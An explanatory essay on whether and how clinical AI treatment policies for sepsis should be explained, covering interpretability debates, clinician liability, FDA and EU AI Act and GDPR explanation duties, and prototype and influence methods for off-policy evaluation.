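Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can understand directly. Depending on the field, such a model might use only a few variables, or its estimated risk might always rise as a measurement gets worse. She opposes adding explanations to opaque models because such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, the user can't know whether it is wrong for the current patient.

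Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. She proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well readable models perform.

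*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that this standard is too strict. Scientists learn from models that are false, and human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgements. An approximate explanation may still help a clinician predict how the software will respond to a change in the patient. However, the paper concedes that a justification which differs from the actual reason isn't a reliable guide to action. That is a serious drawback for a policy that gives new advice every few hours. If the software cites a falling lactate but the policy responded to something else, the doctor can't count on the advice changing when the lactate rises.

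Rudin's evidence comes from prediction, where researchers can compare models by checking them against what happened. They can't compare treatment policies this way, and off-policy estimates are rarely precise enough to substitute for that check. A rule that depends on "equal performance" would therefore be very hard to enforce. The weaker proposal is practical, and Kalimouttou and colleagues did something close to it when they evaluated three fixed rules for vasopressin alongside their learned policy.

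A readable policy can also be wrong. In the norepinephrine example, the learned policy for the man's state is simply not to raise the dose. Any doctor could understand that rule, but following it would still lead to deaths. Rudin would answer that flaws are easier to find in a model people can read, and sometimes they are. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model for predicting intensive care deaths in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Readers notice that at once because nobody thinks priests cause the deaths. But not raising the dose for a man whose blood pressure is back on target looks like ordinary good care, so reading the rule wouldn't prompt the same suspicion.

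A more reliable advantage of readability is that it makes a policy easier to test. A hospital can write a short rule into its protocol, train staff to follow it and compare wards that use it with wards that don't. The trial then tests the whole policy, and other hospitals can adopt that same policy without buying software.

### Software that supports reasoning

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) object to the assumption, mostly shared by the other two positions, that the software produces an answer for the doctor to accept or reject. They consider "decision support" a misnomer for such systems, because a ready-made conclusion competes with the doctor's judgement and the explanation serves mainly to defend that conclusion. Their main example is sepsis in children. Its definition is disputed and its best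 treatment uncertain, so there may be no single optimal decision for an algorithm to find.

They propose software that helps with particular parts of a doctor's thinking. It could project how a patient might fare under several treatments, show how the projection depends on a pending test result, or point out evidence that doesn't fit the current diagnosis. For the man with pneumonia, the screen might show two possible courses over the next twelve hours, one with more norepinephrine and one with another litre of fluid. The doctor would consider both along with what she hears in his lungs, then make her own choice.

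Sokol and colleagues also describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back, but couldn't say how. Researchers went through individual cases with the nurses and identified the signs they were using, some of which were the opposite of those in adults. The researchers then checked the findings in other hospitals and turned them into a training programme. The example partly supports the tested-benefit view, since the nurses were right before anyone could explain why. But it also shows that explanation can do something a trial can't, because other nurses could learn the signs only after someone had put them into words.

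For treatment policies, however, the projections would come from the same records. In the norepinephrine example, they would wrongly favour leaving the dose alone, and a doctor who had asked the question herself might well find them more convincing than a recommendation alone. Sokol and colleagues say the underlying models must be sound and reliable, and they favour readable ones. Their proposal changes how the doctor uses the model's estimates, but someone still has to show that the estimates are right.

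Reasoning also takes time. To stop users from deferring automatically, Hatherley and colleagues mention making them wait 30 seconds before seeing the advice or having them record their own judgement first. A 30-second wait is trivial for a fluid plan that a doctor reviews every four hours. For a doctor with twelve patients and a policy that gives hourly advice, it adds up to six minutes every hour. If a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, the delay is unacceptable. Sokol and colleagues note that clinicians often ignore software that is slow or disrupts their work, and they recommend choosing the level of automation separately for each task. For treatment policies, their approach seems best suited to decisions a team can discuss on a ward round. In an emergency, a short, already tested protocol would be more useful.

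### Who answers for the order

It is the doctor who signs the order, whatever the software shows her, and she may later have to defend it to the patient's family, her colleagues or a court. If the software recommended what she would have done anyway, she can give her own clinical reasons and needn't mention it. The difficult cases are those where it recommended something else.

If she follows advice she finds surprising and the man dies, "The software recommended it" is a poor defence unless she can say why the advice was right for him. If she rejects the advice and he dies, someone may ask why she overruled a system that its makers describe as better than doctors. Sokol and colleagues mention the suggestion that overruling it could count as malpractice, and reply that such claims of superiority are often technically dubious. Their reply is convincing for most current treatment policies,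 given how the makers estimated their performance.

In interviews about psychiatric care for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another expected that doctors would ultimately be blamed because they are supposed to oversee the system. According to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, patients also expect physicians to explain how AI tools work and to answer concerns about safety, which may be impossible with an opaque model.

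Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that clinicians could be held legally liable for errors over which they have limited control. Studies of other partly automated systems have found that the nearest human operator may take most of the blame when the whole system fails. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that formal liability matters even though a hospital usually pays when a patient sues one of its doctors for negligence. A lawsuit harms the doctor professionally and personally even if she pays nothing, and a company that is never liable for wrong outputs has little incentive to improve its software beyond what is profitable. Rudin makes the same complaint about companies that sell risk scores.

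One response is to give doctors better explanations. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* recommends that physicians be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate it. The doctor could then confirm that the measurements were correct and consider whether the policy had left out something important, such as the man's skin, which would make her better able to answer for those things. But it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the comparison between treatments, because checking it takes the original records and weeks of statistical work.

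Laboratory tests may be a better model for dividing responsibility. A doctor who acts on a lactate result doesn't have to defend the chemistry of the analyser. As Sokol and colleagues explain, she can safely treat it as a black box because manufacturers, regulators and laboratory staff are responsible for making sure it works. Under a similar arrangement for treatment policies, the developer would answer for the evidence of benefit, and the hospital for checking that the policy suits its patients and still works after an update. The doctor would answer for what she can observe and how she used the advice.

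Trial evidence would make this arrangement workable. The doctor could point out that patients had done better when doctors used the software, and that nothing about this man gave her reason to expect otherwise, although the trial wouldn't prove that the software was right about him. Without a trial, she needs clinical grounds that would justify the order without the software. She can then safely follow only recommendations for treatment she would have been willing to order anyway, which greatly limits how far the policy could improve on her judgement.

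## What American and European law requires to be explained

In the United States, a developer can sell some software that advises doctors without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. One condition is that doctors can check the basis of the advice themselves. In the European Union, explanations will be one of many conditions for selling high-risk medical software, and the main duty is to inform hospitals. Patients have a right to an explanation of the software in only a few situations, and they can lose that right if a doctor is involved.

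### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the statute. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which took its current form on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Hourly sepsis dosing |
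|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Avoid analysing medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body | Probably fails, because it analyses repeated vital signs |
| Medical information | Display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Probably fails for the same reason |
| Recommendations | Support or advise a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Fails if it gives one specific dose |
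| Independent review | Let the professional review the basis of the advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

The FDA's examples don't include hourly sepsis dosing, so the last column is an inference from similar examples. The FDA treats software as a device if it looks for signs of deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, or if it detects sepsis and raises an alarm. It also does so if the software uses a radiologist's brain-scan score to say whether a patient with a suspected stroke should start a specific drug.

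The criterion on inputs depends partly on how often someone takes a measurement. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. So do repeated troponin tests over 24 hours when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between these cases. A developer who improves the state by including the patient's history, as Sun and Tang did, therefore also makes the software more likely to count as a device.

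The criterion on recommendations is easier to satisfy. The FDA accepts a prioritised list of options, so the software could show both norepinephrine and fluid with their estimated values and leave the choice to the doctor. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception is unlikely to cover a sepsis policy, since doctors can usually justify several combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

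### What a doctor must be able to review

Under the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should also identify the inputs, explain in plain language how to obtain them and why they are relevant, and say how good the data need to be. A doctor treating the man with pneumonia might need to know how recent his lactate result must be, or whether the software can use a blood pressure reading from an arm cuff.

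Developers should also describe the method, the data and the validation in plain language. For a learned policy, they might explain that the software estimates from past records which doses led to better survival. The description of the data should let the doctor judge whether the past patients resemble hers and whether the developers tested the software on separate data. Developers should also give her the results of any clinical studies used for validation and identify groups of patients in whom the software performed unevenly or was never tested.

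Finally, the output should include relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as a missing or unexpected measurement. The FDA says it also helps to show how the software's logic applies to the individual patient. The criterion therefore calls for elements of recommendation, policy and evidence explanations.

The FDA gives examples of software that passes and software that fails. One program suggests follow-up options for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how far they walk each day. It passes if, among other things, it compares the patient with similar people in its database and flags days with no step count. Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and summarised its performance, but it fails because the doctor can't tell exactly which information it uses, whether the development and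 validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the advice.

These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. Developers may use other approaches, and some may need to test whether doctors can use the information. The guidance also includes a warning against overloading doctors with information.

The criterion requires that a doctor be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but that basis may still be poor. A developer could disclose that an estimate depended on 25 past patients, and a doctor who understood the figure might reject the software. Another doctor might see a page of validation results and assume that somebody had checked them, although the FDA does not have to check them before exempt software goes on sale.

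Disclosing unknowns has a similar limit. A program can easily report that today's lactate is missing, but it can't report that the man's skin is mottled if its developers never had data on skin. The FDA says that the inputs behind a recommendation shouldn't omit material information, which arguably covers this case. But the developers would have to know that the information was material, and the records they learned from might not show that.

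### Daily fluids and hourly vasopressors

One of the FDA's examples of potentially exempt software involves care similar to sepsis treatment. The software interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel, a routine blood test of salts, glucose and kidney function, and recommends several options for intravenous fluids to keep the patient hydrated and prevent acidosis. It is exempt if it also allows independent review. A doctor on a ward round can look at the blood results, compare the options and ask a colleague.

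A sepsis policy may make a fluid recommendation every hour from a stream of vital signs, for a patient whose blood pressure may be collapsing. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt her. The FDA considers both errors more likely when she has to act quickly.

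A developer therefore can't get an exemption for software that recommends hourly sepsis doses by writing a better explanation. This seems right, since a doctor with two minutes to decide could hardly check the explanation.

The guidance doesn't define "time-sensitive" in hours. The AI Clinician's four-hour steps would give a doctor more time, but it recommends specific doses for a life-threatening condition, so it would very probably be a device too. It is less obvious whether hospital insulin software is a device. The FDA regards mealtime insulin calculators for patients as time-critical, which suggests that a policy recommending a dose before each meal would also be a device, even if a doctor reviews the dose.

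### What the developer of a device must show

For most moderate-risk devices, American law requires the developer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A learned sepsis policy has no obvious predecessor and would probably need De Novo classification or premarket approval. Neither automatically requires a randomised trial showing that more patients survive, so a doctor can't infer from FDA authorisation that there was one.

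In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance on devices that use AI. It recommended that developers describe the model, its training and test data, and its performance in relevant groups of patients, and explain how they would monitor it after launch. It also suggested a short public summary known as a model card. A separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, lets developers seek authorisation in advance for specified changes to a model. Lu and colleagues found that retraining alone could change the doses a treatment policy recommends, so a plan that permitted retraining without checking for such changes would be of little use.

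Another federal rule requires some disclosure from developers of electronic health record systems certified under a voluntary government programme. Since January 2025, they have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, training data and measures of validity and fairness. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include a learned dosing policy. But it regulates the record system's developer, so a hospital that buys a policy from someone else may get much less information. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the source-attribute requirement, so hospitals can't be sure it will last.

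### What European hospitals will receive

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, in this case usually the hospital. The provider, normally the developer, must supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider tested it, known circumstances that could make it less accurate, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance in particular groups of patients and the data used to train and test it.

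"Accuracy" is an awkward measure for a treatment policy, because no record contains the correct dose. Useful instructions would instead report the policy's estimated value, along with the estimate's uncertainty and main weaknesses. Developers who know that doctors adjust norepinephrine according to the patient's skin, and that the records don't mention skin, can reasonably be expected to disclose this as a circumstance that could affect performance.

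Article 13 is less specific about individual recommendations. The instructions must, "where applicable", describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output and include information to help deployers interpret it. This doesn't clearly require the software to give reasons for every dose. A provider might argue that a hospital can use the output appropriately if it has a good account of the policy and the evidence for it, and people who doubt the value of individual explanations would probably agree.

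Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the staff responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system safely. Under the article, providers should also enable staff to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions for people to make.

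The FDA treats automation bias under time pressure as a reason to regulate the software as a device, whereas Article 14 treats it as a risk for providers and hospitals to manage. The European requirement is more specific about what the software and its instructions should allow people to do. But a doctor with twelve patients could be aware of automation bias and still have no time to question an hourly dose. A hospital might have to limit how many patients she supervises or how often the software gives advice to make her oversight effective.

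### When a device counts as high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party. Annex I includes the Medical Devices Regulation, under which private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices.

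Most treatment software meets both conditions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices need assessment by a notified body, and only a narrow category that manufacturers can certify themselves may not meet the conditions. Under the current device rules, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, which requires a notified body. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest. Software for vasopressor dosing in septic shock would probably be in that class.

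The position is slightly more complicated for a policy built into a ventilator. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a component can be a safety component either because it is meant to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people. The guidelines have no worked medical example, but they describe software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although saving fuel isn't a safety function, the software is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by describing a ventilation policy as a tool for optimising settings, because a bad setting can injure the lungs.

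If a hospital meets certain conditions, European device law exempts equipment that it makes and uses only for its own patients from most requirements, including assessment by a notified body. A treatment policy that a hospital builds for itself may therefore not be high-risk under Article 6, even if it recommends the same doses as a commercial product. This could leave a significant gap, because researchers often develop treatment policies from the records of a single hospital.

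### The delay to August 2028

These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. An amendment to the AI Act (published on EUR-Lex), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the date for devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system into use before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A sepsis policy that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore reach new hospitals in 2030 without the instructions that Article 13 would require. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may help patients in some public hospitals. The text doesn't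 specify whether retraining a policy on new records counts as a significant change, but there is a good argument that it should when it changes the policy's recommendations.

The amendment also allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection, provided the limits don't reduce overall protection. The Commission has to specify these limits by 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing points out that manufacturers must satisfy both sets of rules until the Commission does so.

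In December 2025 the Commission proposed a more far-reaching change, moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. The negotiators on the 2026 amendment moved only machinery, but the proposal for devices is still under discussion as part of a separate revision of device law. The German Medical Association (2026) warns of legal uncertainty and reduced patient safety, and wants legislators either to delete the change or to write the high-risk requirements into device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal for the revision as a whole. The full Parliament will vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación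 de los reglamentos* (2026).

In the meantime, device law still requires a clinical evaluation and instructions for use, and manufacturers of class III devices must also publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. For a sepsis policy, this summary could be the closest thing to a public account of the evidence, and a hospital can ask for it before 2028.

### The patient's right under the AI Act

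Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could apply even when a doctor made the final choice.

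However, Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which classifies AI by use, such as recruitment, education and policing. Software that recommends a dose is normally high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I. The man with pneumonia therefore has no right under Article 86 to learn why the software recommended norepinephrine, even if it harmed him. The Act separately requires that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but this duty is also limited to Annex III systems.

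Annex III does cover a few medical uses: triage of emergency patients, pricing of health insurance, and decisions by public authorities about eligibility for healthcare services. If software put the man at the back of the emergency department queue and he deteriorated while waiting, he could ask the hospital to explain its decision. He would have no such right to an explanation of his vasopressor dose in intensive care, even though the dose could be at least as important to his survival.

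It is unclear when patients can first use this right. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but under an amendment, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A hospital could argue that its triage system is not high-risk before then. Article 86 is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

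### Data protection and the doctor's decision

Patients may have a stronger claim to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

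In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

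For a treatment policy, this might mean telling a patient that the software would not have raised the norepinephrine dose if his lactate had been 2 instead of 4. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful to the policy. A simpler model that imitates the policy could meet this requirement only where it reaches the same decision for the same reasons.

In most hospitals a doctor decides whether to follow the software, and her involvement changes the patient's position. If she genuinely considers the recommendation and makes her own decision, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing and Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 15 requires the information "at least" in Article 22 cases, so a hospital may provide it in others, but the patient's clear entitlement is gone. He would therefore have the strongest right to an explanation of software that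 set his dose with no doctor involved, which is also the kind that hospitals are least likely to use for sepsis. (Fully automated dosing would raise a further problem, because Article 22 generally requires explicit consent or a basis in law for such use of health data, and a sedated patient can't consent.)

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs the order. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A patient could argue by analogy that a recommended dose is an automated decision if doctors almost always follow it.

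The Shanghai insulin trial shows how hard this would be to judge, since physicians there adopted nearly all of the software's recommendations. They may have reviewed each one carefully and found little to change, or approved most by habit. A court would need to know what information they saw, how long they spent on it and whether they felt able to refuse. Both judgments concerned credit, so it is uncertain how far they apply to treatment. The GDPR may also change. Legislators were still negotiating GDPR amendments from the same package when the AI Act amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

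Patients can still ask their doctor for reasons. National laws on consent generally require doctors to explain a proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, with exceptions for emergencies. But the doctor can meet that duty by giving her own clinical reasons, and may not have to explain how the software reached its recommendation.

| Who is owed it | What they are owed | Rule | From when |
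|---|---|---|---|
| US health professionals using exempt software | The basis of each recommendation, including inputs, method, data, validation and unknowns | Cures Act, as the FDA interprets it | December 2016; current guidance January 2026 |
| The FDA, for software that is a device | Evidence of equivalence to an existing device, or of safety and effectiveness | US device law | Already applies, before sale |
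| US users of certified record systems | 31 attributes of predictive tools supplied with the system | Federal health-IT certification rule | January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 |
| Users of class III devices in the EU, and the public | A summary of safety and clinical performance | Medical Devices Regulation | Already applies |
| EU hospitals using high-risk devices | Instructions on purpose, performance, limits and interpretation | AI Act, Article 13 | 2 August 2028, with exceptions for existing systems |
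| EU staff who oversee high-risk devices | The means to understand, override and stop the system | AI Act, Article 14 | 2 August 2028, with the same exceptions |
| EU patients affected by an Annex III system, such as emergency triage | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Formally 2 August 2026; Annex III classification from 2 December 2027 |
| EU patients subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | May 2018; clarified February 2025 |
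| EU patients whose doctor genuinely decides | An explanation of the treatment, but not necessarily of the software | National consent law | Already applies |

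## Justifying a recommendation by similar past cases

Doctors often think of patients they have treated before. According to *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025), this is why explanations that use representative cases appeal to them. For treatment policies, however, researchers have mainly used past cases to explain the estimate of a policy's value. Past cases can show how doctors treated people like the man with pneumonia, or how much the evidence depends on a single patient, but it is much harder to use them to show what dose he needs.

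### A few real patients to represent the rest

Importance sampling needs a model of how clinicians chose treatments. Matsson and Johansson (2022), in *Case-based off-policy evaluation using prototype learning*, built this model from prototypes, real past cases that each represent a group of similar patients. Each prototype is one patient at one moment in treatment, so a doctor can look up that patient's earlier history.

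Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, explains the method in more detail. A neural network called an encoder turns a patient's whole history h, including earlier doses, into a list of numbers, e(h). The program compares this list with a stored list zⱼ for each prototype. Developers choose the measure of similarity, and a common choice is

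sⱼ = exp(−‖e(h) − zⱼ‖²)

This equals 1 if the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as they grow further apart. A final layer converts the similarities into a probability for each action, usually in this way:

p̂(a | h) = exp(Σⱼ w(a, j)sⱼ) / Σ over a′ of exp(Σⱼ w(a′, j)sⱼ)

The weight w(a, j) tends to be high if doctors often chose action a for patients like prototype j. Training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the weights to make the recorded treatments as probable as possible and to cluster patients' encodings around the prototypes.

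Suppose there are only two prototypes, a woman in severe shock and a man who was recovering. The man with pneumonia has a similarity of 0.9 to the woman and 0.3 to the recovering man. The weights for raising norepinephrine are 2 for the woman and −1 for the recovering man, and both weights for leaving the dose alone are 0. Raising the dose therefore scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 and leaving it alone scores 0, so the probability of raising it is e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + 1), or 82%.

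The estimated probability that doctors would raise the dose for such a patient doesn't depend on whether raising it helps. If a doctor saw a similar past patient's chart next to a recommendation to raise the dose, she would learn that her colleagues usually raise it for such patients. That might reassure her, but it isn't evidence that the policy improves on what they do.

The prototypes are more useful for breaking down a policy's estimated value. Each patient belongs partly to every prototype, in proportion to the similarities:

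p(j | h) = sⱼ / Σₖ sₖ

The man with pneumonia counts 75% towards the woman's group and 25% towards the recovering man's. If p(j) is the share of patients in group j at some step, and V(j) is the total reward they can expect from then on under the policy, the overall value at the first step is

V = Σⱼ p(j)V(j)

Suppose the severe-shock group makes up 60% of patients at the start of treatment, with a value of 30 under the learned policy and 20 under the doctors. The other 40% have a value of 80 under both. The learned policy then has an overall value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50, and the doctors' treatment has a value of 44, so the whole gain comes from patients in severe shock. A hospital could then look for evidence about those patients. But the estimate for each group still comes from importance sampling and has the same weaknesses.

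### What the prototypes showed about the AI Clinician

Matsson and Johansson applied the method to the AI Clinician, using ten prototypes. One prototype patient had a fast heart rate, low blood pressure and a high organ-failure score, and doctors treated this patient aggressively. Another had milder signs and received low doses of fluid and vasopressor.

At the first step, every patient most resembled either the milder case or a patient for whom the model gave each level of fluid the same probability. Doctors apparently had no settled practice for the second group. For these patients, the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more aggressively than doctors did, and the estimate of its value had a higher variance than in the milder group. An effective sample size can indicate that evidence is thin, but a prototype also lets a specialist judge whether it makes sense to start vasopressors this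 early in a patient like this one.

To get a more stable estimate, Matsson's *Prototype-Based Off-Policy Evaluation* evaluated a policy that follows the AI Clinician for only the first step and the doctors after that. No type of patient benefited greatly. This doesn't support the idea that the AI Clinician's first dose makes a large difference, but it doesn't refute the AI Clinician either, because any benefit may build up over several days.

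A model of doctors' choices seems to lose little accuracy when it uses only a few prototypes. Matsson reports that about ten were enough for sepsis, and that predictions usually needed only the two or three most similar ones. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compared prototype networks and other readable models with black-box neural networks on four medical tasks, including sepsis treatment in 20,932 patients. The readable models that learned from the whole history fitted doctors' decisions about as well as the black boxes. The study deliberately measured only fit, not how well people could interpret the models. Models with similar average accuracy also made different kinds of errors at different stages of treatment, which can matter a good deal for off-policy evaluation.

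Matsson describes a test of prototype networks in a sepsis simulator, where the true behaviour policy was known. Networks with 10 or 100 prototypes produced importance weights further from the true ones than an ordinary neural network did, and the error grew with the number of steps. A model can therefore predict single decisions well and still give a poor estimate of the policy's value.

An analyst could avoid this problem by inspecting the policy with prototypes and calculating the weights with a more flexible network. But the prototypes would then explain a different model from the one used for the estimate, so someone would have to check that the two models agree, at least for the kinds of patients the prototypes represent.

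### Which records carry the estimate

In an example from rheumatoid arthritis, Matsson had an average of 779 patients for evaluating a learned policy, and the effective sample size was 3. A specialist could easily read three charts, but prototypes don't identify which three. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a method that does. They define the influence of a record as the change in the policy's estimated value when they remove that record from the data. For weighted importance sampling, the influence of patient j is

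Iⱼ = wⱼ / (W − wⱼ) × (V − Gⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the patient's weight, W is the total weight of all patients, V is the estimate with all patients included, and Gⱼ is the patient's outcome. In their experiments, Gottesman and colleagues flagged any record whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5%.

Suppose that 41 past patients have a weight above zero. Forty of them have a weight of 1 each, and 18 of these survived and 22 died. The remaining patient is a woman who survived after a series of doses that the policy would have chosen but clinicians rarely did, and her weight is 60. With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, the estimate is

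V = (6,000 + 1,800 − 2,200) / 100 = 56

which corresponds to 78% survival. The woman's influence is 60/40 × (56 − 100) = −66, so without her the estimate falls to −10, or 45% survival. Removing any other patient changes it by less than 3%, and hers is the only record the method would flag.

A doctor who reviews the patient's chart might find that her alarming blood pressure reading came from a disconnected monitoring line and that she was never in shock. The analyst would then have good reason to correct or remove the record, and the policy would no longer appear successful. But even if the chart is accurate and her recovery was typical, the estimate would still depend mostly on her, and it would have been −64 if she had died. Reviewing her chart can't make up for the lack of similar patients.

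Gottesman and colleagues ask experts whether each flagged record is representative, meaning the recorded treatment would probably lead to the recorded next state. If a record isn't, the analyst can declare the estimate unreliable, remove the record and recalculate, or limit the claim to patients whose estimates don't depend on it.

Gottesman and colleagues focus on fitted Q-evaluation, where each record is a single transition from one state to the next. In their main version, the value of a treatment is an average over similar moments when patients received the same treatment. Removing a transition changes the averages for similar moments, and the effect spreads to earlier states that lead to them. They derived exact formulas for these changes, so the program doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation thousands of times.

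The method is also meant to keep the number of records for review small. When an unusual sequence of transitions leads to a high reward, removing one of them can have the same effect as removing them all, so a doctor needs to review only one. In other cases, an influential transition ends in a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next. The records then can't support an evaluation of the policy, and the program can report this without asking a doctor.

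### Trials on a simulator and on intensive-care records

Gottesman and colleagues first used a simulator of tumour growth to evaluate a policy of giving chemotherapy for 15 months and then none until month 30. They knew the policy's true value, so they could compare the warnings with the actual errors.

| Simulated data | Error in the estimate | Flagged records |
|---|---|---|
| Many patients | Under 1% | None |
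| Fewer patients | 38% | A sequence ending where nobody had received the policy's next treatment |
| Some random variation in patients' responses | 8% | Several transitions typical of the expected course |
| Some extreme outliers | 23% | Transitions that departed sharply from the expected course |

The method relies on a clinician to tell the last two cases apart. The paper argues that a clinician would accept the typical transitions and reject the outliers, but it doesn't report that any clinician did so. Outliers are also easier to recognise in a simulation with a known expected course than in intensive care, where patients vary much more and many unusual courses are real.

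Which records are most influential also depends on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three forms of importance sampling to the same simulated data, the five most influential patients were a different set for each. A hospital that has reviewed the influential charts for one estimate therefore can't assume that it has checked the others.

They then used MIMIC-III records of patients with very low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever treatment was most common in the 50 most similar past moments, and the reward depended mainly on the patient's next blood pressure. They evaluated it on 346 stays with 6,863 transitions, six of which passed the 5% threshold. An intensive-care specialist working with the team looked at graphs of each patient's treatment, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness before and after the flagged transition.

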